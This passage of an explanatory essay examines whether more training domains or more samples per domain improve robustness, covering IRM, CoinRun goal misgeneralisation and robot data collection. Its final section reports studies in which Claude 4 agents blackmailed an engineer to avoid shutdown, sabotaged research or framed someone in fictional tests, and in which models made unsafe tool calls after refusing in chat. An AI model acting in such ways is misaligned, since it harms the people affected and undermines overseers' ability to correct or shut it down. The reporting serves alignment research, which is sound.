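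These comparisons are strict because they hold ID performance fixed. With only 1,000 labelled examples, a more efficient model would usually perform better both ID and OOD. Efficiency therefore often helps when labelled data are limited, as the opposing view holds. But in three of the eight combinations, the more efficient models were no more robust on average than less efficient ones trained on enough data to match their ID performance.

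The models in the study are also small by current standards. In a 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that the leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 10,000 times as many as the largest RoBERTa version in the study was trained on. The pattern across tasks could easily differ at that scale.

### A few thousand tumour patches

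The tumour data provide a similar comparison in vision. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues froze networks pretrained on other images and trained only a classifier on top. They used 3,000, 15,000 or 30,000 labelled patches, at most a tenth of the full training set. The table shows average accuracy over the three sizes for five networks with the same architecture.

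| Pretraining | Training hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| DINO, on ImageNet without labels | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| MSN, on ImageNet without labels | 86.4% | 78.8% |
| Larger ImageNet collection, with labels | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| CLIP, on image–caption pairs | 84.9% | 77.3% |
| ImageNet, with labels | 83.4% | 83.2% |

Because every network got the same labelled patches, the first column of percentages ranks them by sample efficiency. DINO and MSN are nearly equal in that column but 5.5 points apart at the new hospital. The least efficient network comes second at the new hospital, six points ahead of CLIP. The exact order could be partly luck, because there is only one new hospital and the tumour patches are concentrated in a few slides, but the efficiency ranking would still have been a poor guide to performance there.

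On ImageNet, CLIP was less sample-efficient than MSN but more robust to shift. With a few labelled images per category, CLIP scored 50.8% on ordinary ImageNet photos and MSN scored 61.4%. On five shifted versions, which included sketches and artworks, CLIP averaged 27.5% and MSN averaged 22.8%.

Singh and colleagues found that no network was consistently the most robust across the datasets, and that methods for improving robustness with the full training set could fail with a few thousand images. Learners' robustness rankings can therefore depend on the amount of data as well as on the shift.

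### Robustness without efficiency

Two studies from 2026 changed one property while leaving the other about the same. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in two ways to help train image classifiers. In explicit guidance, a penalty pushes the network to treat two images as similar when the written descriptions of their classes are similar. In implicit guidance, the image features pass through a frozen block of the language model before reaching the classifier.

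They measured sample efficiency by training on small subsets of CIFAR-10. With 20% of the images, explicit guidance raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.8%, while accuracy with implicit guidance was 79.0%. Explicit guidance also did better under shift, scoring 15.0% on artistic versions of ImageNet objects, compared with 12.1% for implicit guidance and 10.6% without guidance.

The order reversed on a test of resistance to a spurious feature. In a training set of celebrity photos, the women were overwhelmingly blonde and the men were not. Accuracy on women who were not blonde was 27.7% without guidance, 47.7% with explicit guidance and 53.8% with implicit guidance. Implicit guidance, which had not improved sample efficiency at all, gave the larger gain. Gowda and colleagues measured efficiency and resistance to spurious features on different datasets, so this is weaker evidence than testing one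 model on both would be.

*VIGOR* (2026) reports a similar result in reinforcement learning. Its agent, trained on visually altered scenes, became more robust to distractions it had never seen but learned its tasks about as quickly as TD-MPC2, the method VIGOR builds on. The altered scenes work rather like extra training domains, which would explain why robustness improved without a change in sample efficiency.

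### Pretraining as a supply of domains

Pretraining is the strongest case for the opposing view, because it often improves both sample efficiency and robustness. A large web collection contains photographs, drawings and product pages from many sources, so its E is very large, although it has no labels for the developer's task.

Patel argues in an essay that AI companies have mostly widened and improved their training data, with little clear progress on sample efficiency. A person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, a tiny fraction of what a leading model gets. Patel also calculates that, under a standard scaling law, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to perform equally well. On this account, models handle more situations largely because their training now includes more of them.

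When CLIP appeared in 2021, its unusual robustness to distribution shift could have come from learning with captions, from its training method or from its 400 million image–caption pairs. Fang and colleagues traced it to the data in 2022. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) summarises their result: diversity in the pretraining data was critical for performance on shifted versions of ImageNet.

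This suggests that sample efficiency and robustness have a common cause. Broad pretraining can reduce the number of labelled samples a model needs and also prepare it for new domains. Sample efficiency and robustness will then rise together across models with different amounts of pretraining, but a more sample-efficient learning method with the same pretraining won't necessarily be more robust.

Teterwak and colleagues tested how much the robustness of CLIP-based models depends on what they learned in pretraining. They used five standard domain generalisation datasets, each divided into domains such as photos, sketches and clip art. In each experiment, they fine-tuned models on all but one domain and tested them on the one left out.

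CLIP represents images and text as lists of numbers, which can be compared to measure how closely an image matches a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". Teterwak and colleagues measured this match between each test image and its label before any fine-tuning, and called it the alignment score. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the image often contained the label as text. They then split the remaining images into two groups at a score of 0.21.

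| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-style model without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, the best single method overall | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the test domain as well | 91.0% | 75.8% |

The last row controls for difficulty. Poorly aligned images are harder even for a model trained on their domain, but CLIPood trails that model by 18.7 points on these images, compared with 6.3 on well-aligned ones. The methods that look robust are therefore robust mainly on images that pretraining had already aligned well.

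Fine-tuning with ERM gave lower average accuracy than no fine-tuning. Labelled samples from a few domains can therefore reduce a broadly pretrained model's accuracy in a new domain. The camera-trap images were an exception, because the model had learned little about them in pretraining. It scored 4.5% on the poorly aligned ones without fine-tuning and 16.5% with ERM. A model trained on the same camera locations reached 83.2%.

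The alignment score has a weakness as evidence about coverage. It measures how well the model already connects an image to its label, which is close to measuring whether the model would label the image correctly. A low score may mean that pretraining included few similar images, or that the object is small and the scene cluttered. Teterwak and colleagues also compared each test image directly with the most similar image in a collection of 400 million used for pretraining, but this similarity predicted accuracy much less well than the alignment score did. Similar images in the pretraining data are therefore not enough if the model has not learned to connect them to the right concept.

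Singh and colleagues' results fit the same account. Without fine-tuning, CLIP averaged 57.4% on the shifted versions of ImageNet, more than twice its score after they trained a new classifier on a few labelled images. On tumour patches from the new hospital it scored 51.6%, barely better than chance. Web images cover everyday objects in many styles, but CLIP apparently learned very little from them about telling a tumour from healthy tissue.

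### What does a broader prior cost?

Even if wide pretraining helps with new domains, making it as wide as possible may not be best, because a learner with a very broad prior needs more evidence to settle on an answer.

Suppose a learner has to estimate a number from a single measurement with a noise variance of 1. In familiar tasks, the true number varies around zero with a variance of 1. A narrow learner that assumes exactly this halves every measurement, and its mean squared error on familiar tasks is 0.5. A broad learner that assumes a variance of 25 hardly adjusts the measurement, and its error is 0.93. On an unusual task where the true number is 5, the narrow learner's error is 6.5 and the broad learner's is 0.96. The narrow learner's assumption that the true number is close to zero makes it efficient on familiar tasks but also causes its large error on the unusual one.

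Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a related trade-off for models that learn a new task from a few examples in their input. They assume two-stage sampling, with N pretraining tasks in place of domains. One of their bounds on the gap between training and expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and longer sequences of samples from the same tasks do not in general bring the bound to zero.

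They then vary how often the distribution produces unusual tasks. More unusual tasks help the model identify the right task under shift, but make it generalise worse when pretraining data are limited. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general-purpose models, describes this as a trade-off in which the model needs less data from each task but starts from a less sample-efficient prior.

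Training on a wide range of tasks does not guarantee good coverage, because the model may see some kinds of task only rarely. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) analyses models that learn to predict sequences from a wide mixture of sources. Its guarantee under shift requires that no source be more than C times as common in use as in pretraining. If a developer uses the model only on a family of sources that made up 1% of pretraining, C is 100, and the model's average error on that family could be up to 100 times its average error in pretraining.

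This is the same weight ratio as before, but over sources instead of inputs. If a source is absent from pretraining, no finite C is large enough. The guarantees in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) likewise assume that pretraining could have produced every task the model is used on.

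## Can a better method or a better choice of domains make up for having few?

The bounds on the number of domains treat hospitals as random draws, so they don't help a developer choose which hospital to add next. Most of them also apply to learners that combine the hospitals' data or look only at error rates. A developer with three hospitals can instead use a training method that compares the hospitals with each other, or choose the fourth hospital based on what its data would reveal.

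### What comparing domains can reveal

Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST to demonstrate *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), a method that compares domains. IRM splits a model into a representation, which turns the input into features, and a predictor, which turns the features into an answer. It minimises the total training error, on the condition that the predictor is the best possible one for those features in each training domain separately.

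The table gives the probabilities that a learner with unlimited data would find in the two training domains of Coloured MNIST.

| Probability that the label matches | First training domain | Second training domain | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| colour | 80.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| both, when they agree | 92.3% | 96.4% | 94.4% |
| colour, when they conflict | 57.1% | 75.0% | 65.4% |

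ERM uses only the pooled column, while IRM uses the two columns before it. No predictor that uses colour is the best one in both domains, so only shape meets IRM's condition. With unlimited data from just these two domains, IRM therefore learns the shape rule, which is 75% accurate in every domain.

This gives extra samples from the same domains a use they don't have in ERM. With 100 images per domain, the standard error of the difference in colour's reliability between domains is 5 percentage points, so a true difference of 10 points could easily look like noise. With 10,000 images per domain, the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

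Finite samples also cause a problem because measured probabilities never match exactly across domains. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) took three domains in which shape is a stable guide and changed their error rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might. The only rule that still met the condition used by practical versions of IRM was one that ignores the image.

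The practical algorithm therefore turns the condition into a penalty, which applies if multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in some domain. Suppose the labels are −1 and 1, and the model outputs 0.7 or −0.7 according to colour, which is the best colour rule for the pooled data. The best outputs would be ±0.8 in the domain where colour is 90% reliable and ±0.6 in the other. Scaling the outputs up would reduce the error in the first domain, and scaling them down would reduce it in the second, so both domains add to the penalty. A shape rule that outputs ±0.5 incurs no penalty in either domain.

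Arjovsky and colleagues reported that this algorithm scored 66.9% in the test domain, against 17.1% for ERM. But Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky's team chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the test domain, which a developer could not do.

### A penalty that more domains do not fix

The penalty is weaker than the condition it replaces. Kamath and colleagues show this with a variant in which shape is 90% reliable everywhere, and colour is 80% reliable in one training domain and 75% in the other. Shape is now more reliable than colour in both, and when the two conflict, all the methods predict the label that shape indicates, though their confidence differs.

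| Method | Answer when shape and colour agree | Answer when they conflict | Loss when colour is 10% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the exact condition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the penalty at full strength | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The table gives the answers for an image whose shape indicates the label 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The penalised version relies on colour even more than ERM does and has the highest loss in the new domain.

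This happens because the penalty tests only whether scaling all the model's answers by the same factor would help in each domain. In both training domains, the last model in the table is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they conflict. These errors cancel out, so no common scaling improves the result. The same is true in every other domain of this type, however reliable colour is.

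More domains of the same kind therefore don't remove the false solution. Kamath and colleagues prove that IRM with the full penalty selects the same solution however many domains are added in which colour gives the wrong label less than 28% of the time. It switches to the shape rule only if colour's error rate, averaged over the training domains, is between about 29% and 71%. Adding a few domains in which colour is a poor guide would bring the average into that range.

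Neural networks trained on this variant with the penalised version did about as well as those trained with ERM. On the original Coloured MNIST, the penalised version did clearly better, but the network with the best training objective had a higher test loss than a predictor that ignores the image.

### Why IRM can need thousands of domains

Coloured MNIST has one spurious feature, but real images have many, and a learner can combine them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse the consequences in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, assuming unlimited samples from every domain.

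Suppose the tumour detector has two spurious readings, stain shade and brightness, each with the same amount of random variation. At hospital A, tumour raises the stain reading by 2 units and brightness by 1, and healthy tissue lowers them by the same amounts. At hospital B, the effects are 1 and 2. Neither reading has a stable relation to tumour, but tumour raises their sum by 3 at both hospitals, so the sum passes IRM's test even though it is entirely spurious. At hospital C, tumour raises the stain reading by 1 and lowers brightness by 1, so the sum carries no information about tumour there. No other combination of the two readings passes the test at all three hospitals.

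The general argument counts equations in the same way:

1. In each domain, the label shifts the average of every spurious feature by some amount. These amounts and the size of the random variation differ between domains.
2. For a weighted combination of the features, the best predictor depends on the shift in the combination divided by its variance. The combination looks invariant if this ratio is the same in every training domain.
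3. Each training domain supplies one equation, and each spurious dimension supplies one weight to choose. With no more domains than dimensions, the equations typically have a solution.
4. A rule that uses this combination along with the invariant features has more information than one that uses the invariant features alone. Its training error is lower, so IRM prefers it.

IRM is therefore guaranteed to find the invariant rule only if E is larger than the number of spurious dimensions. Each domain after the first removes only one of the dimensions a misleading rule can use. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and three hospitals, 998 remain. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a rule based only on spurious features can beat the invariant rule in every training domain if those features are strong enough.

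This requirement is stricter than the bounds on average error because the rule must work in any domain, including one where every spurious relation reverses. The requirement also depends on a simple model in which the features are normally distributed and the input is a linear mixture of them.

Without the linear assumption, counting domains may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only invariant features for inputs close to the training domains and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 100 spurious dimensions, the region close to the training domains can contain all but about four in a million training examples. Only the examples outside it contribute to the penalty, so the penalty is tiny. Almost all the data from a moderately different hospital would also fall outside the region, and if the spurious relations reverse there, the model gets more than 97% of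 cases wrong.

The number of samples needed to distinguish such a model from the invariant rule grows exponentially with the number of spurious dimensions, so exposing it by collecting more samples is impractical. However, the proof shows only that the bad model exists and nearly satisfies IRM's objective, not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction depends on training domains that barely overlap, so the model can in effect memorise where each one lies.

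### Can stronger assumptions replace domains?

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of training domains needed from the number of spurious dimensions to roughly its logarithm. The method makes more use of each domain by checking whether, for a given label, the features vary and correlate in the same way in every domain, whereas IRM tests whether the label has the same relation to the features.

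The method divides the training domains into small groups. With the first group, it finds the largest set of feature combinations whose variances and correlations match across the group, and discards the rest. It then repeats this on the remaining combinations, using a new group each time. A spurious combination that happens to match in one group is very unlikely to match in the next, so every round removes a large share of the spurious dimensions and none of the invariant ones. If each round removed half of the spurious dimensions, it would take about ten rounds to remove 1,000 of them and about twenty to remove a million.

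The method depends on strong assumptions:

- The input is a linear mixture of the features, which follow bell curves.
- Given the label, the invariant features have exactly the same distribution in every domain.
- The developer knows how many invariant features there are.
- The spurious features' variances and correlations contain a random component that is different in each domain.

The result depends heavily on the last assumption. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that under their assumptions a simple algorithm could succeed with a fixed number of domains, however many spurious dimensions there are, but they consider it too brittle to use. The random component makes each domain identifiable, and a learner designed to look for it needs few domains. ERM and IRM do not use it, and in the same model both can still fail when there are no more domains than spurious dimensions.

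The second assumption is doubtful for hospitals. If one hospital sees more advanced cancers than another, its tumour tissue will look different for reasons unrelated to staining or scanners. A method that requires identical distributions might then discard useful features along with the spurious ones.

### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, researchers had proposed many methods that use domain labels, but they had often tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared these methods under common conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their DomainBed software included seven datasets and three ways of choosing a model: by its accuracy on held-out samples from the training domains, on a training domain left out of training, or on the test domain itself. With careful tuning, ERM matched or beat the specialised methods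 on average, and none of them beat it by more than about one percentage point.

The result changed how researchers judged new methods, because some of the earlier gains apparently came from weak ERM baselines. Most later tests gave similar results. Aubin and colleagues (2021), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that IRM and related methods did not consistently beat ERM even on simple linear problems. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, compared ten methods on the original Coloured MNIST. ERM scored 28.3% in the test domain and standard IRM scored 15.2%. The best method, another version of IRM, scored 42.8%, which is still worse than guessing.

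That 15.2% is far below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for the same problem. Much of the gap is probably due to different ways of choosing the settings. Results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty, and Kamath and colleagues found no principled way to choose it from the training domains. Choosing it by accuracy on those domains favours a weak penalty, because using colour raises accuracy there.

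The comparison's datasets have only a handful of domains each, and Wang and colleagues argue that this shortage, not the methods, explains the poor results. The comparison also starts from pretrained networks, so its scores partly measure pretraining, as Teterwak and colleagues found for CLIP-based models. Some newer methods, including CLIPood, clearly beat ERM in that setting. The comparison is still good evidence that the methods available in 2020 could not make up for a shortage of domains in ordinary image tasks, but it doesn't prove that comparing domains is useless.

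### A coin that is always on the right

If the training domains all contain the same misleading pattern, a method cannot detect it by comparing them. In the platform game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end both earn full reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the standard levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agents kept going in all 114 cases where they reached it, apparently because they had learned to move right.

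In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels. But a coin often lies in the agent's path, and a baseline agent used to estimate how often that happens got it in 55.50%. The 3.6-point difference may be only because the trained agent survived longer.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Agents pursued the coin far more reliably when 2% of levels were altered, which is 2,000 levels in a set of 100,000, and altering a larger share helped further. Another 100,000 standard levels would not have distinguished the two goals.

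Such a small share can be enough because the two goals earn the same reward in the unaltered levels. Going for the coin earns more in the altered ones, so even a few of them make it the better goal overall. Coloured MNIST is harder to fix this way because colour is ten points more reliable than shape in the pooled training data. Suppose we add images from a domain where colour is only 10% reliable. ERM switches to shape once colour's average reliability drops below shape's 75%. This happens when the new images make up more than 13.3% of the total, so a 2% share would leave ERM following colour.

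The kind of change made to the training levels also matters. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the coin experiment, placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level, even where it had never seen one. Langosco and colleagues had less success with a similar change to a maze game, in which the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Perhaps heading for the corner was still an easy way to get near the cheese, whereas an agent that runs straight past a coin gets nothing.

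When more than one goal fits the training levels equally well, the agent's built-in preferences determine which one it learns. In another maze, researchers trained agents to reach a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training implied that colour mattered more than shape, so the designers might equally have wanted the line.

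### Does it help if the domains are further apart?

Zheng and Teng argue that a large difference between training domains lets a learner, even plain ERM, find the invariant rule. Their main experiment always used two training domains and varied how reliable colour was in one of them. The table gives accuracy in the unseen domain, where colour is 10% reliable.

| Method | Colour 90% and 80% reliable in training | Colour 90% and 50% reliable in training |
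|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| ERM on grey images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

In a further series with ERM, as the gap widened from 10 to 55 percentage points, accuracy rose from 28% to 56% in the unseen domain and fell from 84% to 73% in the unchanged training domain. So when there are only two training domains, the choice of the second can matter a great deal.

For ERM, however, the cause is probably the drop in colour's average reliability rather than the distance between the domains. Replacing 80% with 50% lowers that average from 85% to 70%, which is below shape's 75%. ERM pools the domains, and in this dataset the pooled distribution depends only on the average. Two domains at 100% and 70% are three times as far apart as the original pair but have the same average of 85%, so ERM would still learn the colour rule. With two identical domains at 70%, it would learn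 the shape rule.

The same applies to their regression experiment, which replaced three domains with thirty. ERM's estimates came closer to the true relation, but the new domains also had much noisier spurious features on average. A single domain with equally noisy spurious features would have had a similar effect.

The distance between domains matters for a method that compares them, since a difference of 40 points is much easier to detect than one of 10. This fits the results for IRM, which scored about 13 points below ERM with the similar pair and 8 points above it with the dissimilar pair.

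Zheng and Teng's theorems do not settle the question. They give an upper limit on the share of training domains in which an estimated rule differs from the correct one, and the limit falls as the permitted difference between domains grows. Zheng and Teng state this limit for any estimated rule, but it cannot hold in general, because a rule that is wrong in every domain differs from the correct one in 100% of them. They also acknowledge that their theorems do not account for the number of samples per domain or the complexity of the hypothesis class.

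### Which factor should the next examples vary?

A team collecting robot data can vary the lighting, camera position, table height and other factors, but rarely has time to vary them all. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025) uses data the team already has to estimate which change would help most.

Suppose the existing demonstrations include 60 with unusual lighting or table textures. The method works as follows:

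1. Remove those 60 demonstrations and train a policy on the rest.
2. Put them back in stages, training a new policy at each stage.
3. Test each policy in the conditions where the robot will work, and fit a power law to its success rate.
4. Extend the curve to predict the effect of further demonstrations of the same kind.
5. Repeat this for the other factors, then spend the budget on those with the steepest predicted rise.

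The curves show success across all the target conditions, so they include any effect that varying the lighting has on, for example, robustness to camera position. The table compares ways of allocating a given number of extra demonstrations, with success rates averaged over five simulated tasks.

| How the budget is spent | 20 extra demonstrations | 100 extra demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| By factored scaling curves | 54.9% | 66.9% |
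| On the factor where the robot succeeds least | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| Equally on all factors | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| By weights from Re-Mix, an earlier method | 45.0% | 47.2% |

Using the curves to allocate 20 extra demonstrations achieved nearly as much as spreading 100 equally. Adding demonstrations for the robot's weakest factor was less effective, because a condition can be hard even when more examples of it don't help much. The curves don't always have this advantage. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the factors were about equally important, and dividing 20 demonstrations among all of them in proportion to their curves gave 67.5%, compared with 62.0% for concentrating on the top two.

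On real robots, the method beat the best alternative by up to 26 percentage points. But each policy had only about 15 real-robot trials, which gives a standard error of up to 13 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The simulated results are much more reliable because each policy had about 4,000 trials.

Robots that started from a pretrained model gained most from visual variety, such as new lighting and textures. Varying the positions of the robot and the objects further added little, probably because the initial data already covered those positions well. Counting domains would have weighted both kinds of variation equally.

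The main obstacle for other fields is the third step, which requires tests in the target conditions. Developers of a tumour detector, for example, would need labelled slides from the kind of hospital they hope to serve. Zha and colleagues partly avoid this by replacing the success rate with a measure of how similar the policy's representations of images from the target conditions are to its representations of the training images. This measure needs images from the target conditions but no labels or trials, and in three simulated tasks it guided data collection about as well as the real success rate.

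### When more environments make an agent worse

In the experiments that varied samples and domains separately, adding domains such as rooms or game levels usually helped and at worst did little. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, report a case where performance fell sharply when domains were added. They assembled 200 environments for agents that choose actions based on images, including Sudoku, Othello, sliding-block puzzles and mazes with locked doors. Each type of environment is a domain, and a program generates new instances of it. They kept 30 for testing and used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter model on growing subsets of the other 170.

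In one experiment, every training environment supplied 256 samples. Success in the held-out environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Fewer samples can't explain the decline, because the number per environment stayed the same and the total was more than two and a half times as large.

Success in familiar environments declined too. On new instances of 20 environments that were in every training set, it peaked at 66.3% with 40 training environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. The agent had practised those 20 just as much in both cases, so the drop suggests that the environments interfered with each other during training. With far more than 256 samples per environment, the agent might have learned them all.

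A smaller test supports the idea of interference. It compared one model trained on six environments with six models trained on one each. Joint training lowered the average score from 48.4% to 43.2% when the agent saw images, but only from 70.4% to 69.5% when it received the same information as text. The logic of the tasks was the same in both versions, so the interference seems to come from learning to read several kinds of image at once.

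Zhu and colleagues then chose a smaller training set in four steps:

1. They collected 40 attempts at each environment from two models of different strength.
2. A language model divided each attempt into abilities, such as identifying where the target is. Across the 200 environments, this produced 72 core abilities.
3. They scored each candidate environment by the new abilities it would add, minus its similarity to environments already chosen, minus its conflict with them. Two environments conflict if training on one pushes the model's weights in a direction that makes it worse at the other.
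4. They added the environment with the highest score and repeated this until the set covered all the core abilities, which took 30 environments.

The table compares training sets with 256 samples per environment. Single-turn tasks need one answer, while multi-turn tasks need a series of actions and have a separate score out of 100.

| Training set | Held-out single-turn tasks | Held-out multi-turn tasks |
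|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 9.5 |
| 30 at random, spread across categories | 17.9% | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen by the method | 21.0% | 12.2 |
| All 170 | 20.5% | 9.8 |

The chosen 30 did at least as well as all 170 with less than a fifth of the data. The half-point lead on single-turn tasks is too small to mean much, but the lead over the random 30 is clearer. Without the part of the score for avoiding conflict, the method chose 34 environments, and the agent's multi-turn score fell to 6.8, below that of the untrained model. Choosing by similarity between written descriptions of the environments also worked less well, with 16.3% and 8.3, perhaps because environments with different descriptions may exercise the same abilities.

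These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier peak of 36.4%. Both experiments used the same 30 held-out environments, yet training on 60 environments that the method did not choose apparently gave much better results than training on the 30 it chose. Unless the two scores measure different things, the method missed a much better training set. The evidence that too many environments can hurt performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that this method finds the right ones.

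### What does a count of domains leave out?

A count of domains leaves out how much weight each one has in training. Suppose a developer has 29 hospitals in which colour is 85% reliable and adds one in which it is 10% reliable. If all 30 supply equal numbers of patches, the new hospital provides 3.3% of the data, less than the 13.3% needed to change ERM's choice. Min-max ERM, which chooses the rule that performs best in its worst training domain, would drop the colour rule as soon as this hospital was added. Adding the right domain may therefore be useless unless the training method is sensitive to it, and a method that compares domains doesn't help if colour is equally reliable in all of them.

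The value of a few domains depends partly on how the developer found them. The CoinRun researchers could fix the agent's goal with a few altered levels because they knew that the coin's position was the problem. A developer who knows that staining causes the detector's errors can look for one hospital that stains differently. For problems that nobody has thought of, choosing hospitals at random is safer, but it takes more of them, because three will usually miss a peculiarity that affects one hospital in ten.

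## Does the argument hold for the safety training of language models?

Developers cannot list in advance every situation in which people will use a language model. They use examples from some kinds of situation to train the model to be honest and decline harmful requests, and people then use it in others. Here, a domain is a kind of situation, such as answering questions in a chat window, answering in another language, or working as an *agent*, which carries out a task through a series of actions in software. A sample is one training conversation, and an error is a harmful or dishonest response.

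Standards of good behaviour mostly stay the same across these domains. If it is wrong to help with a fraud in conversation, it is also wrong to carry one out with an agent's tools. But an agent's inputs look unlike anything in a chat. A model that has learned to avoid harm and one that has only learned to refuse harmful requests in words may behave the same on chat data, just as a policy that goes for the coin and one that runs to the right behave the same on standard CoinRun levels.

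### From words to actions

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested this difference on five models with 2,304 prompts, comparing the models' answers in text with the tool calls they chose. In the worst case, a model made an unsafe tool call for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. A model's refusal rate in chat also poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls.

In four of the five models, the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented fewer than half of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so the weaker signal seems to be only part of the cause. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found a similar gap when language models controlled robots, although it used only one wording per task and few trials per condition.

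These studies tested finished models, so they show a gap but not which part of the training produced it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, investigated the cause of one such gap. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Perhaps the safety training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake, or training for other skills had encouraged it. The safety training also might not have covered such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

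Kutasov and colleagues now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools. In their experiments, further reinforcement learning improved behaviour, which counts against the other two explanations.

### More examples of the same dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios similar to the test situations, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well in these scenarios. The model's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the AI also discussed its ethics and values lowered the rate to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of such text, from 29 million to 85 million tokens, lowered it to about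 1%.

Separate automated audits, which looked for a much wider range of misbehaviour, showed no improvement from this training. More data from one kind of situation reduced error there but not elsewhere, which is close to the strong form of the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with later methods. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

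Training on a test also makes the test less useful, because a good score no longer shows how the model will behave in a new setting. Adding the held-out hospital to the training set causes the same problem.

Optimising for benchmarks can still produce methods that work more widely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents tried to raise scores on several public benchmarks at once. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks may have helped, because a quirk that raises one score is less likely to raise them all.

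*DIVE* (2026) varied the number of examples and the number of domains separately, though it measured skill with unfamiliar tools, not safety. One arm kept the total at 12,000 examples and raised the number of domains from one to four. The other added examples without adding variety. The first arm consistently did better, and on most out-of-distribution tests the gap widened with the largest sets.

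### Is safety harder to transfer than skill?

A learner may need more training domains to behave safely than to behave competently. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) compared learners that copy one of two teachers. The plain teacher only carries out the task, while the safe teacher also avoids or copes with risks.

Their theory concerns a controller for a system whose state x changes according to

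next x = A·x + B·u + D·w,

where u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance. Each task puts a different penalty, Q, on the state. The plain controller minimises the expected cost, and the safe controller minimises the highest cost that disturbances of a limited total size could cause. With unlimited samples, the learner knows the right controller for every training task exactly, but it still has to work out the right one for a new Q.

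This is harder if the right controller changes quickly as Q changes. Let L be the fastest rate at which it changes. If x is a single number, and both B and the cost of acting equal 1, their theorem becomes

L for the safe controller ≥ (L for the plain controller) / (6|A|),

provided that |A| is below about 0.26. With |A| = 0.05, the safe controller's rate is at least 3.3 times the plain one's. If |A| is above 1/6, the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe rate is higher, but in simulations it consistently was.

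The experiments measured how far the learner's actions were from its teacher's. The units differ between settings, so only numbers from the same setting are comparable.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, unlimited samples | Plain | 0 | 14 |
| Linear control, unlimited samples | Safe | 0 | 1,266 |
| Simulated drone | Plain | 0.3 | 25 |
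| Simulated drone | Safe (avoids danger zones) | 0.6 | 145 |
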